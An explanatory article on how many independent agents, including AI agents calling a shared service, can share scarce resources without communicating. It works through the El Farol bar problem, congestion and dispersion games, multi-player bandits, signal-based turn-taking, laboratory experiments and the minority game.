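# Can many independent AI agents share scarce resources without communicating?

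## What does it mean to share a resource without communicating?

Sharing a resource without communicating means that many separate decision-makers draw on one limited supply, and none of them can ask the others what they are about to do. Each does well to use the supply when most of the others don't, and to hold back otherwise. This is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Drivers picking between two roads face it, as do traders looking for the same bargain. AI agents now face it too. These are programs, usually with a language model at the core, that act for someone without a person approving each step. Agents built by different companies and run by different customers can easily call the same online service in the same minute.

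Economists call such a situation anti-coordination because the agents gain by choosing differently from one another. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is the opposite, since everyone gains by choosing alike. The typical failure is herding, in which many agents make the same choice at once when they would do better to spread out.

### Arthur's bar

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) introduced what is now known as the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that used to offer Irish music on Thursday nights. Each week 100 people decide independently whether to go, and the evening is pleasant only if the bar is not too crowded. In Arthur's version that means fewer than 60 guests, while most later versions also allow exactly 60. The people make no arrangements with one another beforehand and know only how many came in past weeks.

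Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, replace the guests with AI agents and the bar with a shared service. In each round, N agents decide whether to request one unit of a resource, such as computing power, bandwidth or energy, from a system with capacity C (60 in Arthur's bar). A round with more than C requests is an overload, and a round with fewer leaves capacity idle. The analogy fits a service that slows to a crawl for all its users when overloaded, since a crowded bar is unpleasant for everyone in it. It fits less well if the service handles the first 60 of 100 requests and rejects the rest, because an overload then does much less harm.

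Sharing a resource without communicating means that agents can't exchange messages before they choose, so they can't agree on who uses it when. No central assigner, such as a dispatcher or booking system, decides for them. They also can't check how crowded the resource is before choosing, because they all choose at the same time.

Agents that don't communicate can still have a fair amount of information. Arthur's guests learn last week's attendance whether or not they went. In *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, Whitehead (2008) models learners who have less information, since those who stay home don't find out what the evening would have been like. An agent calling an online service is often in the same position as Whitehead's learners, because it learns only from the calls it makes, including errors from failed ones. A public status page moves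 it closer to the position of Arthur's guests. Such a page is a shared signal, meaning information that all agents see in the same form. Mori and Johnson gave each agent the values of N and C, the attendance of the last five to ten rounds and its own past results, but didn't tell it the other agents' instructions or that the others were language models. The venue can also influence all the guests without any communication between them. In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) describe a variant in which the bar adjusts its prices to expected attendance.

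More information can make agents worse at sharing a resource. In *Coordination Failure and Congestion in Information Networks*, Bell, Sethares and Bucklew (2000) simulated agents that solved a congestion problem with limited knowledge but did much worse with full information.

### Why a shared forecast defeats itself

Suppose a newspaper printed a forecast of Thursday's attendance and all 100 people believed it. A forecast of 40 would send all 100 to the bar, and a forecast of 80 would keep them all at home. Either way, the forecast would be wrong because people believed it. In *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Arthur compares this to the Liar's Paradox. A better forecaster with more data would not help as long as everyone trusted the same one.

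One solution is for people to use different forecasting rules. In Arthur's example the last five attendances are 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Someone whose rule is "the same as last week" expects 35 and goes. Someone whose rule is "the same as five weeks ago" expects 76 and stays at home. Arthur wrote several dozen such rules, randomly gave each of 100 simulated guests 6, 12 or 23 of them, and had each guest follow whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance varied from week to week but averaged 60. On average, 60% of the rules in use forecast a number below 60 and 40% a number above it, though the rules in each group kept changing. The split corrects itself because if 70% of the guests expected a crowd for a while, only 30 people would turn up, rules that forecast about 30 would become more accurate, and more guests would start coming.

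Arthur asks what would happen if all the guests held the same set of rules. They would all see the same record, rank the rules in the same order and make the same choice, so the bar would be either packed or empty. This question matters in practice for agents that run on copies of one model.

The other way out is for people to hold beliefs about the odds of finding room instead of about attendance. Farago, Greenwald and Hall, in *Fair and Efficient Solutions to the Santa Fe Bar Problem*, score an evening in an uncrowded bar as +1, an evening in a crowded bar as −1 and an evening at home as 0, so a person should go if the chance of finding room is better than one half. If everybody believes it is better than one half, everybody goes and there is no room, and if everybody believes it is worse, nobody goes and there is plenty, so both beliefs turn out to be wrong. The only shared belief that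 can be correct is exactly one half, which gives nobody a reason to prefer going or staying home.

### Equilibria, good and fair

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. At the bar, any outcome in which exactly 60 of the 100 people go is an equilibrium, because none of the 60 wants to leave and none of the 40 at home wants to be the 61st guest. There are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such equilibria, one for each possible group of 60. Bell (1999) points out in *Reinforcement Learning in a Nonstationary Environment* that these outcomes waste nothing, but that none of them has everyone following the same fixed choice. Identical agents that reason identically cannot split 60 to 40. They need symmetry breaking, some difference between them that lets them choose differently, and without messages it is not obvious where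 this difference should come from. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, Kets makes this complaint about the general assumption in classical game theory that players will settle on one of the equilibria, when it is far from clear that they would.

In a symmetric equilibrium, all agents request the resource with the same probability, and none can gain by changing its own probability alone. Whitehead proved that the bar problem has exactly one. With the scoring above, the equilibrium probability is approximately C/N, so each person goes with probability 0.6, using private randomness (a random number that only that person sees). This is fair because everyone has the same chance of going. But people gain almost nothing from the bar, because going is worth no more on average than staying at home. Everyone would be better off if everyone went with probability of about 0.5, but then the bar would nearly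 always have room, and each person would do better by going every week. Bell likens the result to the overuse of any common resource.

We can judge a population of agents against three benchmarks: a perfect assignment, independent coin flips and full herding. The table gives the payoffs for each with 100 agents and a capacity of 60. Farago and colleagues calculated the payoffs for the coin flips, and the payoffs for the other two follow from the same scoring.

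| Yardstick | Average attendance | Standard deviation | Rounds in overload | Total payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect assignment (exactly 60 go) | 60 | 0 | 0% | 60 |
| Independent coins, p = 0.5 | 50 | 5.0 | about 2% | 47.8 |
| Independent coins, p = 0.6 | 60 | 4.9 | about 46% | 0.5 |
| Full herding (all go in 60% of rounds, none in the rest) | 60 | 49 | 60% | −60 |

The independent-choice benchmark is the result if every agent flips its own coin with the same well-chosen probability, p. The right choice of p depends on how much harm an overload does. Mori and Johnson use p = C/N because it makes average demand equal to capacity, and they acknowledge that any lower p gives fewer overloads but more idle capacity. For 100 agents, lowering p from 0.6 to 0.5 removes nearly all the overloads and leaves about 10 places empty on an average night.

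A small case is easy to check by hand. Three agents share one slot and each requests it with probability 1/3. Nobody asks in 8 rounds out of 27, exactly one agent asks in 12, and two or three ask in the remaining 7, so the overload rate is 25.9%. In general, with independent coins, the probability of overload is

P(A > C) = 1 − Σ (N choose a) pᵃ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵃ, summing over a = 0, 1, …, C,

where A is the number of agents that make a request.

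### What a little correlation does

That formula depends on the agents being independent. Pairwise correlation, written ρ, measures how far two agents' choices move together across rounds: it is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. Mori and Johnson work out its effect on attendance as follows. Score each agent's choice as 1 for a request and 0 otherwise. If every agent requests with probability p, each choice has variance p(1 − p), and there are N of them. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The sum is

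Var(A) = N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With N = 100, p = 0.6 and ρ = 0, the variance is 24 and the standard deviation is 4.9. Raising ρ to 0.05 multiplies the variance by 5.95, which increases the standard deviation to about 12.

A correlation of 0.05 between agents' choices is too small to notice by watching one pair. Two agents with p = 0.6 make the same choice in 52% of rounds if they are independent, and in 54.4% if ρ = 0.05. Across 100 agents, though, this correlation undoes about two fifths of the reduction in overload risk gained by lowering p from 0.6 to 0.5. If attendance stays roughly bell-shaped, agents that each request with p = 0.5 now overload the service in about one round in five, up from one in fifty. Getting back to one in fifty would mean leaving about 25 places idle on average instead of 10.

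At p = 0.6, Mori and Johnson's conclusion that correlation raises the probability of overload needs a qualification. In a large population with average demand at capacity, nearly half of all rounds overload even without correlation, and the wider spread in demand that correlation produces need not change that share much. It does make the overloads worse. A typical one grows from about 4 requests over capacity to about 10, and rounds below capacity fall short by correspondingly more.

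The bracketed term grows with N, so the same correlation increases the standard deviation by a larger factor in a larger population. With 4 agents, ρ = 0.05 raises it by about 7%, which a short experiment could easily miss. With 10,000 agents and capacity 6,000, ρ = 0.05 raises it from 49, or half a percent of the population, to about 1,100. Unlike independent choices, correlated choices do not average out as the population grows, so a provider cannot count on large numbers alone to smooth demand.

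The identity also puts the three benchmarks on one scale. Full herding has ρ = 1, and independent coins have ρ = 0. An assigner who draws a fresh set of exactly 60 names every week produces a slightly negative correlation, ρ = −1/99, because giving one person a place leaves one fewer for everyone else. At this value the bracket is zero, so attendance never varies. For attendance to be steadier than with independent coins, the agents' choices must therefore be slightly negatively correlated, which is hard to arrange without messages.

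Research on these games often reports volatility, the variance across rounds of the sum of the agents' choices, divided by the number of agents. Lower volatility is better. When the two options count as +1 and −1, agents choosing by fair coin flips have a volatility of 1. When a request counts as 1 and no request as 0, every figure is a quarter as large, so coin flips give 0.25.

### Three ways to fail

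A population can get the average wrong, with too many or too few agents making requests round after round. Feedback corrects this fairly easily. Arthur's guests corrected it with crude rules, and Challet, Marsili and Ottino argue in *Shedding light on El Farol* that it takes no intelligence at all. A rule picked at random from all possible rules forecasts attendance below the bar's capacity of 60 about 60% of the time, so guests with random rules would fill the bar to capacity on average. For them the hard question is whether agents can shrink the swings around capacity. They study it with the minority game, a simplified version of the bar in which an odd number of agents each pick one of two sides and the smaller side wins.

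Those swings are the second failure, which correlated choices cause. Challet and colleagues measure the average squared distance between attendance and capacity. This equals the variance plus the square of the gap between average attendance and capacity, so it combines both failures. For independent coins with p = 0.5 it is 25 + 100 = 125. For coins with p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.05 it is about 143, all of it variance. The two totals are similar, but the first population almost never overloads the resource and the second does about half the time, so this measure alone can't distinguish a cautious population from a herding one.

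Neither figure shows the third failure, in which the same agents always lose. If the same 60 people go every Thursday, attendance is perfect but the other 40 never hear the music. Whitehead proved that guests who learn by simple reinforcement, repeating whatever has worked before, end up in this state, with one group that always goes and another that almost never does. Detecting this failure requires a record of each agent's results, so Mori and Johnson score fairness separately from overload and waste, by how evenly the resource is distributed and how often an agent goes a long time without success.

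## What is the best that agents can do without messages?

In a single round, the choices of identical agents with identical information can differ only by chance, so each agent has the same probability of making each choice. A public signal, such as the date, doesn't change this, because all the agents see the same signal and adjust their probabilities in the same way. Their best result in one round therefore comes from using the best shared probabilities. Over many rounds, they can do much better.

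### The ceiling for one round

Suppose N agents each have one job to run, and there are N identical machines with room for one job each. Without messages, each agent picks a machine at random. A particular machine stays empty only if all N agents miss it, which happens with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ. For large N this is close to 1/e, or 37%, so about 63% of the machines get at least one job. The probability that exactly one agent picks a given machine is N × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)ᴺ⁻¹, which is also close to 37%. The remaining 26% have a collision, meaning two or more agents pick the same machine.

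If a machine that receives several jobs runs one and rejects the rest, about 63 out of 100 agents succeed. If the colliding jobs all fail, as two radio transmissions on the same frequency do, about 37 succeed.

No other shared rule beats these figures. If every agent picks a given machine with probability q, the chance that exactly one of them picks it is Nq(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹, which peaks at q = 1/N. Picking uniformly reaches this peak for every machine, so the agents gain nothing by favouring some machines or by sometimes staying out. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) gives the same 37% as the limit for ALOHA, a radio protocol from 1970 in which devices transmit without coordinating. Small groups do slightly better, with a success rate of 44% for three agents and one slot.

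The ceiling also depends on how finely the resource is divided. The table gives the best shared rule for 100 agents in four cases.

| What the 100 agents share | Best shared rule | Agents served per round | Served by a perfect assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 one-person places; a crowded place serves one agent | Pick a place at random | 63 | 100 |
| 100 one-person places; a crowded place serves nobody | Pick a place at random | 37 | 100 |
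| 60 one-person places; a crowded place serves nobody | Pick each place with probability 1/100, otherwise stay out | 22 | 60 |
| One pool with capacity 60; an overload serves nobody | Request with probability just over 1/2 | 49 | 60 |

The same 60 places serve more than twice as many agents in one pool as they do separately. In a pool, if one agent happens to request a place and another happens not to, the two cancel out, whereas some separate places can be crowded while others are empty in the same round.

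### Staying put after a success

Repetition raises this limit because chance gives identical agents different histories in the first round. One may have had a machine to itself while another collided, and if the agents remember what happened, a single rule can assign them different actions in the next round. Alpern and Reyniers showed in *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem* that indistinguishable agents who cannot communicate can gradually spread out in this way.

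Computer scientists call the general problem a dispersion game, which Cigler and Faltings credit to Grenager, Powers and Shoham (2002). Each agent picks one of several options and prefers the one that the fewest others pick. The goal is a maximal dispersion outcome, in which no agent could move to an option with fewer agents on it. With N agents and N options, each option gets one agent, which can happen in N! ways. The agents don't care which of these they reach, so fairness is not an issue.

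If all agents can see how many picked each option, a simple rule solves the game quickly. An agent that was alone keeps its option, and everyone else picks again at random from the options that did not have exactly one agent. Each settled agent removes one option, so m unsettled agents always have m open options. This is the original problem on a smaller scale, and on average at least 37% of the unsettled agents settle in each round. Out of 100 agents, about 63 are still unsettled after one round, 40 after two and 25 after three, and the last one settles after about ten. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of N, so 10,000 agents need about twenty.

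It matters that a successful agent keeps its resource for good. Wikipedia's *El Farol Bar problem* article describes a rule for customers choosing among as many restaurants as there are customers. The more crowded a customer's restaurant was yesterday, the less likely the customer is to return, and a customer who doesn't return tries another at random. The article says this rule fills about 79% of restaurants, a figure for which it gives no source, against 63% for random choice. Under such a rule, a newcomer can dislodge a customer who had a restaurant to itself, so the customers never all settle at separate restaurants.

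### Musical chairs

Agents often can't see the counts. Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015) study this case in *Multi-Player Bandits*, using the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial in which a player chooses among several slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts. In their version, several players choose at once, and players who choose the same arm collide and get nothing. Each player sees only its own reward and whether it collided, and doesn't know how many players there are.

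Their algorithm has three phases. In the first, every player picks arms at random to learn which arms give the highest rewards and the number of players, N. In the second, each player picks at random among the best N arms until it lands on one without colliding. In the third, it stays on that arm for good, even if players who are still searching collide with it.

Each player can estimate the number of players from how often it collides. If N players pick at random among K arms, each collides with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)ᴺ⁻¹, so a player can measure its collision rate and solve for N. With 10 arms, a player that collides in 41% of rounds concludes that there are 6 players, since 5 would give 34% and 7 would give 47%. Rosenski and colleagues' bound requires about 18,000 rounds for a player to get the number right with 95% probability, but in their simulations of 6 players and 10 arms, 3,000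 rounds were enough.

Once the players know N, each takes at most e²N rounds on average to settle on an arm, or about 740 for 100 players. This bound is loose. By direct calculation, with 100 players and 100 arms, about 10 players are still searching after ten rounds, by which time all of them would have settled if they could see how many players were on each arm. The last player, trying arms at random, takes 100 rounds on average to find the one that is free, and the whole group needs roughly 160. Nobody collides after the last player settles, so the total loss is finite however long the game lasts.

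This result depends on four assumptions: players can see collisions, the number of players stays fixed, there are fewer players than arms, and everyone follows the rule. Researchers have relaxed some of them. *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (2018) covers players who can't tell a collision from an arm that happened to pay nothing. A player that gets a reward above zero knows that it was alone, so musical chairs still works, though more slowly. Players who finish learning early must also keep picking at random for a while, because settling too soon would distort the collisions from which the others are still learning. *A survey on multi-player bandits* describes early algorithms that relied on a prior agreement: when player 1 aims for the k-th best arm, player j aims for the arm j − 1 ranks further down, wrapping around at the end. This avoids collisions from the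 start, but someone has to assign the player numbers.

Players who come and go are harder to handle. Rosenski and colleagues have everyone start again at fixed intervals, which requires a shared clock. With this method, losses grow with the square root of the number of rounds multiplied by the number of arrivals and departures. Starting over is wasteful in short games. In simulations where a player joined or left at regular intervals, the method did worse than an older algorithm over 500,000 rounds and better over 6 million. Rosenski and colleagues left open what happens if players are selfish and don't follow the rule.

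### Taking turns by a meaningless signal

When there are more agents than places, musical chairs leaves some agents without a place forever. Cigler and Faltings studied this case, with N agents that always have something to send over C radio channels, where C is at most N. Even with two agents on one channel, the equilibria are like those of Arthur's bar. Either one agent always sends, which is efficient but unfair, or both send at random, which is fair but gains neither of them anything on average.

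The economist Robert Aumann described a way out in 1974, the correlated equilibrium. An outside device draws one of the efficient arrangements at random and recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring its recommendation. For two agents, a fair coin that assigns the channel to one or the other is efficient and fair. But such a device has to know the game and address each agent separately. Cigler and Faltings replace it with a shared signal that has nothing to do with the game, such as the reading of a common clock. It takes one of K values in each round, and the agents learn what to do for each value:

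1. At the start, each agent picks a random channel for every value of the signal and stores its picks in a table.
2. In each round, an agent looks up the current value. If the entry holds a channel, the agent transmits on it. If the entry is blank, the agent listens to a channel chosen at random.
3. An agent that transmits successfully keeps its entry. An agent that collides blanks the entry with probability p and otherwise keeps it.
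4. An agent that listens to a silent channel writes that channel into its entry.

Suppose ten agents are competing for one channel and p is 1/2. After the first collision about five drop out, then two or three more, until one agent has the channel to itself. It keeps the channel from then on, and the others hear that it is busy and stay away. Sometimes the last few agents all drop out at once. The channel then goes silent, and the agents listening to it start competing again. Each contest produces a winner with probability greater than 1 − p, so the expected time to settle one channel for one signal value is of order log N / (p(1 − p)).

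With several signal values, the agents run a separate contest for each, and each contest has its own random set of winners. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 if all agents get the same share and falls towards 1/N if one agent gets everything. After the contests end, the index is approximately

J = CK / (CK + N − C).

With 100 agents and 60 channels, one signal value gives a fairness index of J = 0.6, because 60 agents always transmit and 40 never do. Ten values raise J to 0.94. Each agent has a channel for six of the ten values on average, and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 10,000. More values make the outcome fairer but take longer to learn, because agents compete for channels separately under each value and make progress only when that value comes up. The expected learning time is still polynomial in the numbers of channels and signal values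 and logarithmic in the number of agents.

Identical agents herd when they all see the same newspaper forecast, but agents with random tables can use a shared clock to take turns. Their tables lead them to respond differently to the same number.

The rule requires less of the agents than musical chairs does. They don't need to know N, and each needs to learn only whether its own transmission succeeded or whether the channel it listened to was free. In simulations with 32 agents, the share of successful transmissions held up until about 1% of observations were wrong, or until agents misread the signal about 10% of the time. Cigler and Faltings report that Wang and colleagues (2011) implemented the method in a real wireless network, using the data packets as the signal, and got two to three times the throughput of random access.

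Agents that forget do more damage. With 32 agents, one channel and 32 signal values, throughput fell to the random-access level of 37% once each agent had about a 1 in 1,000 chance per round of restarting with a blank memory. With 160 values, which made sharing fairer, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 was enough. At these rates, one of the 32 agents restarts about every 30 rounds with 32 values and every 300 with 160, before the contests it disturbs have time to finish.

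Newcomers upset the balance in another way. Cigler and Faltings started with a quarter of the agents and added the others one at a time, all competing for a single channel. When the newcomers tried to transmit at every signal value, the last quarter to arrive got about 4.5 times the throughput of the first quarter. When newcomers held back in proportion to the number already present, they got about a fifth as much as the first arrivals.

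The assumption that everyone follows the rule is weakest when places are scarce. If agents lose nothing by using a channel, a stubborn agent can transmit in every round, and the others then do best to leave the channel to it. Cigler and Faltings suggest discouraging this by making each attempt use energy or require a payment.

### When agents only follow their own interest

The rules so far work because a designer gave them to every agent. Agents that look out only for themselves can also spread out. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, studied what game theorists now call congestion games, in which agents choose among shared facilities and how well a facility serves an agent depends only on how many agents use it. He proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. The same reasoning shows how agents reach such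 an equilibrium.

Two roads that Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, used in a laboratory experiment make a good example. A main road with m drivers takes 6 + 2m units of time and a side road with s drivers takes 12 + 3s. There are 18 drivers. Define a single number for any arrangement of them by adding up the times that the first, second, third and later drivers on each road would face if they joined one by one:

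Φ = Σ (6 + 2k), for k from 1 to m, + Σ (12 + 3k), for k from 1 to s.

If all 18 drivers take the main road, each needs 42 units and Φ is 450. One driver who moves to the side road needs 15 units there and saves 27, and Φ also falls by 27, to 423. The next five to move save 22, 17, 12, 7 and 2 units, and Φ falls by the same amounts, to 363. By then 12 drivers are on the main road and 6 on the side road, and a trip takes 30 units on either road. A seventh driver who moved would need 33 units, so no one else moves.

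This works in any congestion game. When one agent moves, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own cost. Every selfish improvement therefore lowers Φ, and since there are only finitely many arrangements, the improvements must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium need not be best for the group. In this example, a split of 11 and 7 drivers would do very slightly better in total than 12 and 6.

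The argument requires all agents to judge crowding in the same way. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) lets each agent judge differently how bad crowding is. An equilibrium still exists, and from any starting point some sequence of moves, made by one agent at a time, leads to one. But agents who take turns switching to their best option can also cycle without ever reaching an equilibrium.

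The agents must also move one at a time. If all 18 drivers on the main road notice simultaneously that the side road would take 15 units, they all switch, the side road takes 66, and Φ jumps from 450 to 729. The next day the main road looks like it would take 8, and they all switch back. Each driver's calculation would have been correct if the others had stayed put. Agents without messages can't agree on who moves when, so Rosenthal's argument shows that a resting point exists but not that they will reach it.

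Slow learning is one way to get there. Whitehead applied a model of reinforcement learning by Erev and Roth to Arthur's bar. Each person keeps a running total of the payoffs from each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to its total. With probability one, their habits settle into the unfair kind of equilibrium, in which the same people always go. Unlike the drivers who all switch at once, these learners change their habits a little at a time.

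The sorting starts from tiny differences. Suppose average attendance is 60. Someone who goes 90% of the time meets an average of 59.1 other guests per visit, because their own visits make up 0.9 of the 60. Someone who goes 10% of the time meets 59.9. Regulars therefore find room slightly more often, which encourages them to keep going, while occasional visitors are disappointed slightly more often and stop. This reinforcement eventually splits people into two permanent groups.

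The 40 who never go do no worse than they would if everyone flipped an independent coin with p = 0.6. But they lose all the benefit they would get from a rota in which everyone goes three weeks out of five, and that benefit goes to the 60 regulars instead. Learning rules with stronger guarantees don't avoid a fixed split either. Cigler and Faltings tested two general regret-minimizing algorithms from game theory, and both settled every time on one fixed group of C agents that kept the channels.

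### What people do

Economists have tested whether people can share without talking, mostly with market entry games. Each player decides privately whether to enter a market of known capacity. Entering pays more the further the number of entrants falls below capacity, and staying out pays a fixed amount. In equilibrium, the number of entrants equals the capacity or is one less. Groups in the 1980s came so close to this on average that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, writing in 1988, said it looked like magic.

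In *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game*, Erev and Rapoport (1998) varied what 12 players knew to find out how they coordinated. The number of entrants moved quickly to equilibrium, in line with a simple reinforcement model. This suggests that the players didn't need to reason about one another, since people who repeat choices that worked before produce the same average. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* reports totals equally close to equilibrium in larger groups, but also substantial differences between individuals that practice didn't reduce. The players therefore weren't all entering with the same probability, as the symmetric equilibrium requires.

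An average near capacity can hide large swings from round to round. Selten and colleagues ran their two-road game for an unusually long 200 rounds, with 12 groups of 18 people. Six groups learned only the travel time on the road they had taken, and six learned the times on both. The side road averaged 5.98 drivers in the first six groups and 6.06 in the other six, almost exactly the equilibrium number of 6. But the number of drivers on it kept fluctuating until the end, and between a fifth and a third of the drivers typically changed roads from one round to the next.

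These groups still did better than they would have by choosing independently at random. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver would take the main road with probability 0.68, and the number on the side road would have a variance of 3.9. The actual variance was about 3.2 in groups that saw one road and 2.8 in groups that saw both, which is 18% and 28% lower. A group earns 180 points per round at the 12–6 split, and 180 + 6d − 5d² with 6 + d drivers on the side road. The groups therefore lost around 15 points per round to these swings, compared with about 22 under independent random choice. This closed roughly a third of the gap between random choice and a perfect split, and seeing both roads helped only a little.

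The participants had only partly sorted themselves. Just 4 of the 216 never changed roads, but symmetric randomizing would have produced 72% more changes than Selten and colleagues counted. This doesn't contradict Whitehead's theorem, which describes long-run behavior and doesn't guarantee sorting within 200 rounds. People who changed roads more often also earned less. About 44% tended to leave a road after a bad trip, while 14% tended to leave after a good one, apparently because they expected others to crowd in. Selten and colleagues then simulated 18 identical reinforcement learners, each of which could stick to a road or adopt either of these habits. The learners started with the same preferences but developed different ones as their luck differed, and their averages and swings fell within the range of the human groups.

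## What does the minority game show about crowds?

The drivers in the two-road experiment learned from past trips and spread out somewhat better than if each had chosen independently at random. But learning from the past can also make a population spread out much worse than random choice would. In the minority game, which of these happens depends mostly on a single ratio.

### How the game works

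Challet and Zhang introduced the minority game in 1997 in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. In each round, the N agents pick side 0 or side 1, and those on the smaller side win a point. Everyone then learns which side won, but not how many agents were on it.

Each agent remembers the last m winning sides, so there are 2ᵐ possible histories. For m = 2 these are 00, 01, 10 and 11. A strategy is a table that gives the side to choose after each history. There are 16 possible strategies for m = 2, 256 for m = 3 and 65,536 for m = 4. At the start, each agent draws S strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game. After every round, the agent adds a point to each of its strategies that would have picked the winning side, whether or not the agent used it. In the next round, the agent follows the strategy with the most points, flipping a coin to break ties.

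This example game has five agents, m = 2 and S = 2. The four digits of a strategy are its choices after the histories 00, 01, 10 and 11. The game began from the arbitrary history 00 and side 1 won the first round, so every strategy that starts with a 1 has one point. The history is now 01, so each strategy's second digit gives its choice in the second round.

| Agent | First strategy (points) | Second strategy (points) | Side chosen |
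|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0110 (0) | 1011 (1) | 0 |
| B | 1100 (1) | 0001 (0) | 1 |
| C | 0101 (0) | 1110 (1) | 1 |
| D | 1001 (1) | 0111 (0) | 0 |
| E | 0010 (0) | 1101 (1) | 1 |

Side 1 has three agents and side 0 has two, so A and D win. Every strategy with a 0 as its second digit gains a point, which leaves B's two strategies tied with each other, and E's two as well. The history is now 10, so the agents choose by the third digit of their strategies. A and C choose side 1. D chooses side 0, and so does B, because both of its strategies have a 0 there. E's two strategies disagree, so E flips a coin. The others are split two and two, so E will be in the majority whichever side it picks.

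The agents in this game use almost no private randomness. They differ only because they drew different strategies at the start, and they all react to the same signal.

### One ratio

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated 101 agents with two strategies each. For each memory length m, they ran 32 games of 10,000 rounds and measured how much the number of agents on one side varied from round to round. When m was small, the number varied much more than if the agents had chosen by coin flip. The variation shrank as m grew, fell below the coin-flip level, reached a minimum at m = 6 and then slowly rose back towards the coin-flip level.

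The same curve appeared for other population sizes once Savit and colleagues plotted volatility against the ratio

α = 2ᵐ / N,

the number of histories that the agents can tell apart, divided by the number of agents. The table shows what this means for 101 agents with two strategies each. The volatilities come from two theories that the next two parts of this section explain, except at m = 5, where the entry reflects the simulations.

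| Memory m | Histories | α | Volatility (coin flips = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.08 | 2.1 to 4.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | below 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.63 | about 0.22 |
| 8 | 256 | 2.5 | about 0.62 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | about 0.90 |

With a memory of 8, the population's results therefore move part of the way back to those of random choice, and with a memory of 10, most of the way.

The best value of α is hard to pin down from whole-number memories, since at N = 101 they give no α between 0.32 and 0.63. Savit and colleagues first put it near 0.5. In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues then used tables of in-between sizes, such as one with 11 rows, which corresponds to m = 3.46. This moved the estimate to about 1/3, close to the 0.3374 that an exact solution later gave for very large populations. For 101 agents the minimum lies between m = 5.2 and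 m = 5.7.

Physicists call the change at this point a phase transition because the population behaves in qualitatively different ways above and below it. Below it, in the crowded phase, the standard deviation of the number of agents choosing one side grows in proportion to N. Above it, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of N, as it does for independent coin flips. Polenakis and colleagues describe the volatile phase as the one where α is large, but in the simulations volatility is high when α is small, meaning there are many agents and few histories.

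A population can cross this line just by adding agents of the same kind. With m = 3, 11 agents have α = 0.73, which is on the good side, but 1,001 agents have α = 0.008. The number of agents on one side then typically swings by 70 to 100, compared with 16 if each agent flipped a coin. To stay near the minimum, the agents would need to distinguish about one history for every three agents, which requires an m of about 8 for 1,001 agents and about 12 for 10,000.

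Adaptation causes both the harm and the benefit. When Manuca and colleagues gave each agent only one strategy, so it could not adapt, the game fell into a repeating cycle. The size of the swings varied widely between runs but averaged close to the coin-flip level at every value of m.

### Crowds and anticrowds

In *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, Hart, Jefferies and colleagues explain the curve by counting how many agents follow each strategy at a given moment. Agents who follow the same strategy form a crowd, because they make the same choice whatever the history. Each strategy also has an exact opposite (1100 is the opposite of 0011), and the agents who follow the opposite form an anticrowd. An anticrowd of ten always cancels out a crowd of ten, which would otherwise move ten agents at once.

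To do the sum, they keep only 2ᵐ⁺¹ of the possible strategies, chosen so that any two are either exact opposites or agree on exactly half the histories. This barely changes the volatility. The strategies form 2ᵐ pairs of opposites, and the pairs move independently of one another, so their variances add up:

volatility = (1/N) × Σ (crowd − anticrowd)², summed over all pairs.

If all 101 agents follow one strategy, they herd completely and the volatility is 101²/101 = 101. If every agent follows a different strategy and no two strategies are opposites, the sum has 101 terms equal to 1, so the volatility is 101/101 = 1, the same as if the agents flipped coins.

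When m = 3, there are 16 strategies in 8 pairs of opposites. Each agent holds two strategies and follows the one with the better record. Everyone who holds the best strategy uses it, which is 1 − (15/16)² = 12% of the 101 agents, or about 12 of them. Only agents who drew the worst strategy twice use it, which is (1/16)² = 0.4%, or fewer than one. Opposite strategies have opposite records, so the worst strategy is the opposite of the best, and almost nobody plays against the crowd of 12. The net crowd for each pair is the number of agents using the better strategy minus the number using its opposite. From the best strategy down, the eight net crowds are 11.8, 10.3, 8.7, 7.1, 5.5, 3.9, 2.4 and 0.8. Their squares add up to 423, and dividing by 101 gives a volatility of 4.2.

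This is an upper estimate because it assumes that the most popular strategies always score highest. If the opposite of a popular strategy is equally likely to be anywhere in the popularity ranking, the estimate halves to 2.1. Hart and colleagues found that individual simulation runs fall between these two limits. For small α and two strategies per agent, the limits are roughly 1/(6α) and 1/(3α), so doubling the population doubles the volatility.

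A longer memory gives agents more possible strategies, so fewer agents use each one. At m = 5 there are 64 strategies, and many agents hold only mediocre ones. In the simulations, the opposite of the most popular strategy was often popular too, so the crowd using a strategy and the anticrowd using its opposite were close in size and their effects largely cancelled. At m = 10 there are 2,048 strategies, of which 101 agents hold at most 202. Hardly anyone holds the opposite of anyone else's strategy, so nothing cancels and the agents act as if each were tossing a coin independently.

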